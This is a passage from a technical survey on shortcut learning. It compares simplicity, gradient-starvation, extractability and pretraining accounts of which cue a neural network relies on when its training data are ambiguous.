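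With only four cues, a random ordering would match the main ranking once in 24 tries, and one could predict that colour would come first and orientation last without a theory of parameter space. The parameter counts for scale and shape differ by a factor of about four. Doubling the width of every layer would change the count by roughly that much, so the two cues may be only one step apart in the range of sizes tried.

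Parameter count is only a rough measure of program length, because a network with many parameters can have a short description if most of its weights are zero or repeat each other. The procedure also finds the smallest network that gradient descent fit successfully, and a smaller one might exist that gradient descent cannot find. The estimate for a cue therefore partly measures how hard the cue is to learn. A correlation between the estimate and the network's reliance on the cue would be unsurprising even if the abundance of solutions played no role.

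The definition has another problem. Colour and orientation label an ambiguous training set identically, so as labellings of that set they have the same complexity. The estimates could differ only because they came from images on which the cues disagree, which the network in the main experiment never saw.

A defender can accept this. A network's parameters determine its answers on all inputs, including those outside the training set, so two settings that agree in training can still implement functions of very different complexity. But the defender has to specify the inputs on which to measure complexity, and that choice may affect how the cues rank. For example, if all the conflict images had faded colours, following colour might take a more complex function than it does on DSprites.

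### Why simple functions might have more parameter settings

Valle Pérez and colleagues study what they call the *parameter-function map*, which assigns to each parameter setting the function that the network then computes. Suppose that one draws the parameters at random, as when initialising a network. Let $p(f)$ be the probability that the network computes the function $f$. For a discrete set of functions, the claim is

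$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, and $a>0$ and $b$ depend on the network and on the complexity measure but not on $f$.

The bound comes from encoding each function according to its probability. Anyone who knows the network's design can compute how probable each function is and assign shorter code words to more probable functions. A function with probability $p(f)$ gets a code word of about $-\log_2 p(f)$ bits. The code word and a short description of the network's design together fully describe the function. The function's shortest description can't be longer than this one, so $K(f)\le-\log_2 p(f)+c$ for some constant $c$, and therefore $p(f)\le 2^{-K(f)+c}$. True Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so the practical version of the bound replaces it with an approximation and adjusts $a$ and $b$.

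As an example with invented values, let $a=1$ and $b=0$, and suppose that the function that follows colour takes 30 bits to describe and the one that follows orientation takes 50. Their probabilities are then at most $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion, and $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion. If both functions are as probable as the bound allows, random draws produce the colour function $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as often as the orientation function. Discarding the draws that don't fit the training data does not change this ratio, because both functions fit. The ratio doesn't depend on $b$, but it does depend strongly on $a$, and falls to about a thousand when $a=0.5$.

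Scimeca and colleagues' parameter counts can at best rank the cues; they cannot replace bits in this calculation. Colour and scale differ by 3,400 parameters, which with $a=1$ would make colour about $10^{1023}$ times more probable than scale. ResNet-20 could then never have relied measurably on scale, but it did.

The experimental support comes mostly from a tiny network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are $2^{128}$ possible functions of this kind, and the network can express almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew its parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function appeared. They measured each function's complexity by how well a compression method shortens the list of its 128 outputs. Every high-probability function had low complexity. A curve fitted to the counts suggests that the probabilities span about 39 orders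 of magnitude, with most too small to observe directly. Using a different complexity measure, the researchers found a similar correlation in a convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

### What the bound leaves open

The inequality limits how probable complex functions can be, but it doesn't guarantee that simple ones are probable. For instance, a network without hidden layers cannot compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on", so this very simple function has probability zero in such a network, which still satisfies the bound. The bound alone therefore doesn't show that the colour function is more probable than the orientation function, because the colour function's probability could be far below its upper limit.

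Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not prove that a map is biased, only that any bias will follow the upper bound. They add that functions obtained by random sampling typically lie close to that bound. This helps with the functions that random sampling tends to produce, but a function that follows a cue chosen by an experimenter need not be one of them.

Another gap in the argument is that a bias towards individual simple functions need not be a bias towards simple functions as a group. There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, so in the numerical example there are about a million 50-bit functions for every 30-bit one. If each is a million times less probable, the two groups are equally probable. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports roughly this balance in small networks, with random draws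 spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. The choice of cue then depends on how many different functions count as following orientation. A network that follows a cue on 95% of conflict images can deviate on the rest in a vast number of ways. More training data eliminate functions that fit by luck, but if the data are all ambiguous, they do not eliminate functions that agree with colour on the training images and do something else on the conflict images.

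According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so is biased towards simplicity by that measure. The theory's appeal to simplicity is therefore substantive only if the measure is fixed independently of the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several such measures, including compressibility, the length of the shortest logical formula, and how often the output changes when a single input flips, and found that probability correlated with all of them. They leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real data.

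### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

The second premise concerns training. The bound describes random weights, but training does not draw weights at random. The proof in the preceding section for a linear cue and a 3-slab cue shows how gradient descent can favour a cue for reasons other than the volume of its solutions, which the proof does not use.

Defenders reply that gradient descent behaves much like random sampling from the settings that fit the data. Their main evidence is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small batch of examples. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, stopping each at perfect training accuracy, and counted how often training arrived at each function. They then estimated how often random sampling would give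 the same function, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The two probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on data including images and film reviews. Under random sampling, the functions that fit the training data differed in probability by up to hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found functions among the few that were highly probable.

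This is substantial support for the general premise, but it does not test whether the premise explains which cue a network relies on. The researchers treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels on a test set. A network that follows colour and one that follows shape would therefore count as the same function unless the test set included images whose colour and shape indicated different labels, and the study used standard datasets.

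Further support comes from experiments that vary the bias and measure the effect on trained networks. Mingard and colleagues did this in their 2023 paper with tanh networks, in which a larger spread of initial weights weakens the bias towards simple functions. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs of a seven-input task and tested them on the rest, with 1,000 initialisations for each setting. When the correct function was simple, networks with the strong bias generalised much better. They typically arrived at functions simpler than the correct one, while networks with the weak bias arrived at more complex ones. The difference present in the random weights therefore persisted through training. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), also concludes that the bias at initialisation, combined with the data, predicts what gradient descent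 finds.

Changing the spread of the initial weights also changes where gradient descent starts and how it moves, so the experiment does not isolate volume completely. Valle Pérez and colleagues reported signs that training and sampling differ. The weights of trained networks had a spread about ten times smaller than they had assumed for the sampling, and agreement between training and sampling was much worse when they assumed a smaller spread. They suggest that SGD may find flat solutions more often than the volume of those solutions would imply.

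Direct comparisons of random sampling with SGD have given conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew entire sets of weights at random until one fitted the training data. With few training examples, the resulting networks were about as accurate on new data as networks trained by SGD. They proposed that solutions that generalise well occupy more volume, a claim now called the volume hypothesis. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the random sampling with up to 32 training examples and found that SGD did better. They attribute the earlier result to details of initialisation and loss scaling.

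*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) extended the comparison to training sets too large for guessing to work. It used networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, so the number of possible settings is finite. A method from statistical physics estimates how many of these settings have a given accuracy on the training and test data. The method flips a few weights at a time and steers away from accuracies it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed to visit all accuracies equally often shows how many settings each one has. Among the settings that fit the training data perfectly, the most common test accuracy is the one that random sampling would almost certainly produce. The results for the smallest of the three networks, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), were as follows.

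| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap generally shrank as the training set grew, but for a deeper network on MNIST it rose from 8 points at 300 images to nearly 13 at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce, and that the abundance of solutions matters more as data accumulate. But even at 600 images, gradient descent was ahead by 5 to 14 points in all their networks, so it was still finding solutions unlike the typical one. Their networks were also small and used a kind of weight that most networks don't have.

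It is unclear which side of this trend an ambiguous training set falls on. DSprites supplied a great many training images, but they covered only the combinations in which the cues agree, and adding more of these does nothing to separate colour from shape. A direct test would be to sample networks at random from those that fit an ambiguous set, give them a conflict test, and see whether they follow colour as often as trained networks do. Neither Scimeca and colleagues nor the studies that compared sampling with training did this. Scimeca and colleagues' evidence establishes a stable ranking of cues and a plausible link between that ranking and complexity, but it remains a conjecture that the abundance of solutions connects the two. Two of their results count mildly against it. The networks relied more on scale than on shape, although shape had the larger basin, and on the faces they relied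 more on gender than on age, although gender had the steeper surroundings.

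## The view that the cue easiest to extract wins

Another view attributes a network's reliance on a cue to the course of training, rather than to properties of the functions it could end up computing, such as simplicity or the abundance of solutions. Some cues are far easier than others to decode from a network whose weights are still random, and the first gradient steps mostly strengthen these easy cues. Once the network can predict the labels correctly from one of them, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so further training does little to strengthen the others.

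Simple cues are often easy to learn, so this view frequently predicts the same winner as the simplicity view. The predictions differ when a simple cue is faint or a complex one is prominent.

### Symbols and patterns

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels with three classes and two fully predictive cues. One cue was the arrangement of 27 scattered pixels, which were spread evenly in the first class, gathered at the centre in the second and towards the corner in the third. The other cue was the number of plus signs (one, two or three) among three small, randomly placed symbols, each a plus sign or a cross.

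They trained fully connected networks on 22,500 images and tested them on images with both cues or only one. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units had the following average accuracies over five runs.

| Training images | Tested on both cues | Tested on patterns alone | Tested on symbols alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.5% | 96.2% | 33.3% |
| Patterns alone | 79.2% | 99.3% | 33.5% |
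| Symbols alone | 67.9% | 38.7% | 100% |

A network trained on both cues performed at chance on the symbols, although the same kind of network learned them perfectly when they were the only cue. Training converged after an average of 95 epochs on patterns alone, 849 on symbols alone and 46 on both cues together. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that the loss has two equally deep minima, one for each cue, and that training ends at the one it can reach in fewer steps.

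Removing a cue also makes an image unfamiliar, which could lower accuracy by itself. The accuracy of the network trained on symbols alone fell from 100% to 68% when patterns appeared alongside them. Another test avoids this problem by keeping both cues but giving 23% of the images a pattern from the wrong class. The network trained on both cues scored 75.6%, close to the 77% it would score by always following the pattern.

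The researchers then put the same share of wrong patterns into the training data. The network with one hidden layer of 100 units now learned both cues, scoring 85% on symbols alone and 77% on patterns alone. Networks with ten hidden layers scored only 33% to 42% on symbols alone, although those with 100 or 500 units per layer had learned the symbols almost perfectly when symbols were the only cue in training. The extra depth apparently made the symbols harder to learn when the pattern was also present, even when the pattern was often wrong.

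These results fit the view, but they don't distinguish it from the simplicity view, because counting symbols at arbitrary positions is also the more complex rule by most measures. Training on both cues stopped long before the 849 epochs it took to learn from the symbols alone, so the networks might have learned something about the symbols if training had continued.

### Colour, shape and texture

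Before training began, Hermann and Lampinen measured how easy each cue was to extract. Each of their Trifeature images shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. The shape's position and rotation vary at random, as does the texture's rotation. There are 100 versions of each combination, which makes 100,000 images.

In untrained networks of two standard designs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the most decodable cue, followed by shape and then texture. Each cue had seven possible values in this test, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time, and all three cues were decoded more accurately than that.

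Next, they trained networks on 4,900 images in which two cues predicted the label perfectly and a third was irrelevant. One set paired shape with colour, and another paired shape with texture. They then fitted new classifiers to the trained networks' activations, using images in which the cues varied independently. If shape and colour had always agreed in these images, a classifier could have appeared to read shape while reading colour.

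When AlexNet was trained on data in which shape and colour both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable afterwards and shape much less so. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was much more decodable than texture. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the most decodable after training, followed by shape and then texture, which was also the order before training.

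This evidence is limited. A random ordering of three cues would match the predicted one once in six tries, and the two designs used the same images, so they are not independent tests. Hermann and Lampinen did not pair colour with texture, so the ranking of those two is an inference. The measure is indirect evidence of reliance, since a cue that was easy to decode before training might stay so even if training did nothing to promote it. Their separate experiment with an XOR cue did measure reliance, and the networks relied more on the cue that was easier to decode before training.

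The ranking also may not hold for other images. Hermann and Lampinen note earlier findings that networks trained on ImageNet photographs classify more by texture than by shape. To predict which feature a network will rely on, someone using this view would have to measure how easily that network can extract each feature from the particular images.

### A two-cue calculation

A model with two cues and a few weights shows how a network can come to rely much more on a cue that is only slightly easier to extract. The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published result.

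Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the inputs be

$$x_1=\alpha_1y,\qquad x_2=\alpha_2y,\qquad \alpha_1=2,\quad \alpha_2=1$$

Both cues are fully predictive, and one threshold at zero is enough for either. They differ only in size.

First take a linear model, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. On every training example,

$$m=y f(x)=\alpha_1w_1+\alpha_2w_2=s_1+s_2$$

where $s_i=\alpha_iw_i$ is the share of the output that comes from cue $i$. The loss is some function $\ell(m)$ that falls as $m$ grows. Write $g=-\ell'(m)$ for the push that the loss gives towards a larger $m$. With the usual classification loss, $g=1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.5 when $m=0$ and about 0.007 when $m=5$. With very small gradient steps, the weights change at the rate

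$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=g\,\alpha_i$$

The factor $g$ is the same for both cues. If $G$ is the total push accumulated so far, the integral of $g$ over time, then

$$w_i=\alpha_iG,\qquad s_i=\alpha_i^2G,\qquad s_1:s_2=4:1$$

A larger cue contributes more to the output because its larger input makes its weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight. The first cue contributes four times as much as the second throughout training, and the model always follows the first when the two conflict. The second cue alone could have produced the whole output, but it supplies only a fifth because the first cue raises $m$, which slows the growth of both weights.

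Now replace each weight by a product of two, $w_i=a_ib_i$. This is a *two-layer diagonal linear network*, in which each cue has its own path through both layers. The gradient for each factor contains the other factor:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=g\,\alpha_ib_i,\qquad \frac{db_i}{dt}=g\,\alpha_ia_i$$

Let all four factors start at 0.1, so that both products start at 0.01. Then $a_i$ and $b_i$ stay equal, $w_i=a_i^2$, and

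$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=2a_i\frac{da_i}{dt}=2g\,\alpha_iw_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i=0.01\,e^{2\alpha_iG}$$

Multiplying by $\alpha_i$ gives the shares:

$$s_1=0.02\,e^{4G},\qquad s_2=0.01\,e^{2G}$$

The larger share reaches 1 when $e^{4G}=50$. Then $e^{2G}=\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$, so $s_2\approx0.071$, and the ratio has risen from 2 to 1 at the start to about 14 to 1. Each product grows in proportion to its own size, so the ratio of the faster one to the slower one increases the longer they grow. Smaller starting weights need more growth, which makes the final ratio larger. If the products start at $\varepsilon$, the ratio when $s_1=1$ is $\sqrt{2/\varepsilon}$, or about 141 for $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

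In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) derived the same kind of exponential growth for a two-layer ReLU network with the hinge loss. In their simplest case, each class consists of one repeated input vector, and the output grows faster for longer vectors and for more frequent classes.

The linear model also separates this view from the two before it. Counting thresholds cannot rank the cues, since each needs one. The abundance of solutions favours the larger cue, but less strongly than gradient descent from zero, which always produces a model that follows the larger cue on conflicting inputs. If one draws the two weights independently from the same normal distribution and keeps only the pairs that fit the labels, about 70% of the models do so. The pairs that fit fill a half-plane of 180 degrees, and those that also follow the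 larger cue fill about 127 of them.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues gave the name *gradient starvation* to the process in which learning one cue takes away the gradient needed to learn another. To demonstrate it, they brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a standard network to tell them apart. The network classified new photographs altered in the same way with 100% accuracy, but scored only 43.2% on unaltered ones. It had not learned to use the animals' shapes, even though they were present throughout training.

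They attributed this to frequency, since brightness was a cue in every image while a detail such as whiskers appeared in only some. They also proved a bound for a simplified case in which one cue appears in every example of a class and another in only a tenth. If training stops once the network is 99.99% confident on all examples of the class, its confidence on an input with only the rarer cue is at most 72%, even though that cue never occurs in the other class.

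Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a general theory in *Gradient Starvation*. Their introductory example has two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. The researchers then shifted the points just enough to open a narrow gap along that axis. The network now used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training for longer, adding weight decay or dropout, and changing the optimiser or the architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

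To define starvation precisely, they use the fact that a very wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters, $\hat y=\Phi_0\theta$. The matrix $\Phi_0$ records how each output responds to each parameter at the start of training. They multiply each row by the example's label and decompose the result:

$$Y\Phi_0=USV^{T}$$

Each column of $V$ is what they call a feature, a direction in which changing the parameters changes the outputs. The number $s_j$ on the diagonal of $S$ is the feature's strength, and $U$ records how much of each feature each example contains. The *response* $z_j$ measures how strongly the network's outputs express feature $j$, and $z_j^*$ is its value at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

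$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0$$

Making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. The main theorem shows this for two slightly overlapping features of unequal strength, in a binary task with cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) and weight decay.

The theorem is narrower than the explanation it supports. It starts from a case in which each feature belongs to its own example and then adds a small overlap, whereas every example in an ambiguous training set contains both cues. The researchers expect the same reasoning to hold more widely, and their experiments go beyond the theorem's assumptions.

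The definition also compares only the end points of training for different feature strengths, not how gradients change during training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the original work did not explicitly show gradients shrinking over the iterations. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) provides some of this evidence for an imperfect cue. Once the networks had learned a shortcut, the gradients from the examples it classified correctly nearly vanished, while in one setting the minority of exceptions produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient. A fully ambiguous set has no such exceptions to sustain the gradient.

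A feature in this theory also differs from a cue. In the two-cue calculation, all training examples are identical up to sign, so the decomposition yields a single feature that mixes the cues in the ratio 2 to 1. One cue can starve the other in the formal sense only if the two vary somewhat independently across examples, as the shape and colour of real objects usually do.

### Spectral decoupling and its limits

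The proposed remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

$$L=\sum_i\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\hat y_i^{\,2}$$

With the penalty, a network can no longer lower its loss indefinitely by becoming more confident in one strong cue. In the theory, the penalty removes the feature strengths from the equations that couple the training examples, so a strong feature no longer hinders the learning of a weak one. In the example with points in a plane, the penalty restored the curved boundary.

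Pezeshki and colleagues also tested spectral decoupling on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label in 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images.

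The network trained with the penalty had still learned the colours. On blank coloured images it scored 9.4%, as expected of a network that follows colour, but it was much less confident than the ordinary network. When a digit was present, its shape could therefore outweigh the colour. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the harm comes from failing to learn the harder cue, not from learning the easy one.

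The task with celebrity photographs was to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The training set was not fully ambiguous in either task. For the digits, the researchers also chose the penalty's strength with access to the test data, and they caution that the result shows only that such control over features is possible.

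In the linear two-cue model, the penalty cannot change the 4 to 1 shares. It depends on the weights only through the output, so it multiplies both weight changes by the same factor. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, conclude that in linear networks trained on data that mostly follow a shortcut, the shortcut can still dominate the decision boundary when a method such as spectral decoupling controls the size of the outputs.

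Their result also bears on a rival explanation of why networks prefer strong cues. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) attributes the preference to training approaching the solution with the largest margin, rather than to the order of learning. In its linear experiments, the model relied more on an enlarged but imperfect shortcut than on a perfectly predictive cue. The training loss had fallen to about $10^{-9}$, so the model had fitted even the examples where the shortcut failed.

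The rival explanations cannot be told apart in the linear two-cue model, because the first gradient step produces weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and that ratio also gives the largest margin. Because the shortcut persists under an output penalty, Lim and colleagues infer that the margin cannot be the only major cause.

### Measuring ease before training

Like simplicity, ease must be defined in advance, because the view would be circular if the easy cue were by definition the one that a network learns first. Wolnitza and Dellen come close to this problem when they define a cue's complexity as the number of iterations a network needs to learn it. Their measure still has some content, because they timed each cue in separate networks with no competing cue available. But it explains which cue a network learns when several are available by how quickly networks learn each one alone.

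Decodability before training is a better answer because it does not depend on what the network later learns. The ranking of colour, shape and texture was the same before and after training, though this was not guaranteed. Hermann and Lampinen recommend examining untrained networks to predict, with little compute, which cues a trained one might use.

There is also reason to expect that a linear classifier's accuracy on a cue helps predict whether a network will rely on it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that the representations in different layers of an image network were very similar during the first few epochs, but much less so later. The paper takes this as a sign that the network is nearly linear at first, and suggests that this might explain why crude shortcuts appear early. If so, a cue that a linear classifier can read would have an advantage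 early in training.

But decodability doesn't account for the size of a cue. In the two-cue calculation, a linear classifier can decode both cues perfectly, yet one supplies 4 or 14 times as much of the output as the other. The feature strengths of Pezeshki and colleagues do account for size, and one can compute them before training. But they describe directions in parameter space, so someone still has to work out which cue each direction corresponds to.

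Learning a cue first does not fully explain why a network favours it, either. In follow-up work, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that the activations of networks trained to report several cues still favoured some cues after the networks had learned them all. *Representation biases* (2025) found that training on the hard cue first narrowed the gap between it and the easy cue, but that learning order explained only part of the gap.

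### The same cues under different optimisers

A stricter test would change how prominent a cue is without changing the rule that connects it to the label. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) did this in *To Use or not to Use Muon* with images of handwritten digits, each with one added lit pixel. The pixel had a different position for each digit, so the pixel and the handwritten digit each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network with SGD, then tested it on images whose pixel indicated the wrong digit.

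The network followed the handwritten digit more often than the pixel, and this pattern was stable over 100 epochs. The result counts against the simplicity view, since the position of one pixel is arguably a much simpler cue than the shape of a digit. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage over another optimiser, Muon, on images with the digit alone, which they attribute to the pixel becoming the stronger cue. Brightness changes the size of the pixel rule's gradients without changing the number of thresholds the rule needs.

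The choice of optimiser also mattered. An SGD step is larger in directions where the gradient is larger, whereas Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix so that it has about the same size in every independent direction. On the same original images, a network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often than the digit. Linear classifiers could still read both cues from the last hidden layer under either optimiser, so in this experiment a lack of gradient had not prevented the network from learning to represent the less-used cue.

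The two-layer calculation suggests why this happens. If every factor grew at the same rate regardless of the size of its gradient, the two products would stay equal, and the shares would stay at 2 to 1 instead of reaching 14 to 1. Dragutinović and colleagues describe the corresponding contrast in deep linear networks, where gradient descent from small weights learns the strongest component first, while a simplified Muon learns all components at the same speed.

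Findings about the optimiser Adam are mixed. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that on a synthetic task gradient descent learns a linear predictor, while Adam learns a nonlinear one that is closer to the best possible. But switching to Adam did not help in the starvation example with points in a plane, and Dragutinović and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam could rely on the added pixel more than those trained with SGD.

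How easily a feature can be decoded from an untrained network cannot predict these differences between optimisers, because the untrained network is the same whichever optimiser then trains it. To predict which feature the network comes to rely on, a measure of ease would have to take into account how the optimiser updates the weights.

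## The view that earlier training decides

Developers train most networks in practical use on a large body of general data (*pretraining*) and then on a smaller set of examples for a particular task (*fine-tuning*). How easily a network can extract a cue during fine-tuning depends on what it learned in pretraining. In an untrained network, the form of a sentence's main verb is much harder to extract than the presence of the word "the". After enough pretraining, the verb form may be as easy to extract, or easier. According to this view, the network will then rely on the verb form, even if the fine-tuning data are the same.

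In one version of this view, a network still relies on the cue that is easiest to extract, but earlier training determines which cue that is. Another version holds that earlier training can also make a network prefer one of two equally easy cues. The two versions are hard to tell apart in experiments because the same pretraining could both make a cue easier to extract and make the network prefer it.

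### Grammar against surface cues

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic cues with one of five surface cues. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and every sentence labelled 0 had neither property, so either cue alone fully predicted the label. Identifying the main verb takes some grasp of grammar, because other verbs in the sentence can also end in "-ing". For example, the main verb ends in "-ing" in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not in "Cats who are eating mice purr". The conflict test used sentence templates that the network had not seen in fine-tuning.

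The researchers pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a language network that learns by predicting hidden words. Three versions learned from 1 million words, three from 10 million, three from 100 million and three from 1 billion. A thirteenth, the public version, had learned from an estimated 30 billion. After fine-tuning on purely ambiguous data, the first twelve mostly followed the surface cues. Only the public version tended to follow the grammatical cues, and it still followed the surface cues much of the time. When the surface cue was the word "the", it was the only version that usually followed the grammatical cue.

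Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the training sentences with ones for which the cues predicted different labels and the grammatical cue was correct. The more pretraining a network had, the fewer of these sentences it needed to rely on the grammatical cue.

| Words of pretraining | Disambiguating examples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | shift still incomplete at 1% |
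| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | shift already under way at 0% |

With about 10,000 training sentences, 0.1% is ten sentences. Only the 0% condition compares two perfect cues.

Networks became able to use grammatical cues long before they came to prefer them, so inability to learn these cues does not explain the early preference for surface cues. When Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks on one cue at a time, most learned nearly every cue almost perfectly. The exceptions were two grammatical cues, which networks pretrained on less than 100 million words learned poorly, and the researchers left those cases out of the comparison.

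The exact point of the change is less certain. The results for 30 billion words come from a single network, which other researchers had trained. Its training data also included news, web pages and stories, while the smaller training sets contained only Wikipedia articles and self-published books. The networks trained on 1 million words were also smaller than the rest. The cleanest comparison is between 10 million and 1 billion words, where the network size and the kinds of text stayed the same. Over that range, more pretraining reduced the number of disambiguating examples needed, but the networks still did not favor grammar without any such examples.

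*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) proposes that predicting hidden words during pretraining might help a network rely less on a misleading word. If that word is sometimes hidden, the network learns to estimate it from its context, and so comes to depend more on the rest of the sentence. The analysis assumes that the misleading word is strongly associated with the label but that only the more reliable cue predicts the label perfectly, so it does not cover two perfect cues.

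### Ease as description length

If a network can learn two cues equally well in the end, accuracy cannot show which is easier. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used a measure that also counts how many examples it takes to learn a cue. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have a list of sentences, and only the sender knows which of them contain the cue. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the code for the next block. With two possible labels and blocks that end at positions $n_1<\dots<n_B$, the total length in bits is

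$$\mathrm{MDL}=n_1+\sum_{b=1}^{B-1}\;\sum_{i=n_b+1}^{n_{b+1}}-\log_2 p_b(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $p_b$ is the classifier trained on the first $n_b$ examples. The abbreviation stands for *minimum description length*. The first block costs one bit per label because there is no trained classifier yet.

A cue has a short description if the classifier learns it quickly and accurately. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and the first block of 100 takes 100 bits. If the classifier then assigns a probability of 99% to each correct label, the other 900 labels take about 13 bits, for a total of 113. If the probability stays at 60%, they take about 663 bits, for a total of 763.

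Lovering and colleagues compare a target cue $t$, which always determines the label, with a spurious cue $s$ that accompanies it in training. The relative extractability of the target is

$$\frac{\mathrm{MDL}(s)}{\mathrm{MDL}(t)}$$

A ratio above 1 means the target is the easier cue. If $s$ took 113 bits in the example and $t$ took 763, the ratio would be about 0.15. Marty and colleagues also use description length to predict which cue a network will rely on. Here the classifier starts from the pretrained network, so the same cue can have a long description for one network and a short one for another.

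The second quantity is the evidence against $s$, which is the share of training examples that contain $s$ without $t$. When this share is zero, every example has both cues or neither, and both cues are fully predictive, but any higher share makes $s$ imperfect. For each pair of cues, the researchers tried seven shares from 0% to 50% to find the smallest at which the fine-tuned network classified almost perfectly.

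They did this for 20 pairs of target and spurious cues, using grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The target might be whether a verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious cue whether the sentence is long. The easier the target was relative to the spurious cue, the less evidence the pretrained language networks needed. The rank correlation between relative ease and evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier cue, T5 learned to follow it even when the training set was ambiguous, with no evidence against the spurious cue.

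These results look slightly cleaner than they are because the researchers tested the language networks on only three of the four combinations of cues. They left out sentences with the target but without the spurious cue, which were often hard to construct. A network that answered 1 only when both cues were present would therefore have passed.

The measure is also less independent of the outcome than it may seem. All of the network's weights change while it learns the cue, whereas the decodability tests on untrained networks used a frozen network. The description length therefore measures how quickly a network learns each cue alone, as does Wolnitza and Dellen's count of iterations. Lovering and colleagues add that they have not established causation. They compared cues that differed in extractability but did not take one cue and make it easier to extract.

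Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found the same pattern when GPT-2 learned from rewards instead of labels. The network continued film reviews and earned reward for a positive continuation if the prompt contained the target cue, and for a negative one otherwise. When the target and a spurious cue were both perfectly predictive, the network earned more reward on prompts where they conflicted the more extractable the target was relative to the spurious cue. For harder targets, it needed evidence against the spurious cue in some of the examples, from 1% for one pair of cues to 50% for another, in which the target involved counting spaces. The pattern describes only successful training, because the researchers excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither cue.

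A model can infer a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If the examples fit two rules and the model consistently favours one, gradient descent on those examples cannot be the cause. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that pretraining produces a strong bias of this kind and that adding simple explanations to the examples could shift it. The paper also notes that extending extractability to prompts is not straightforward.

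### Changing the earlier training and nothing else

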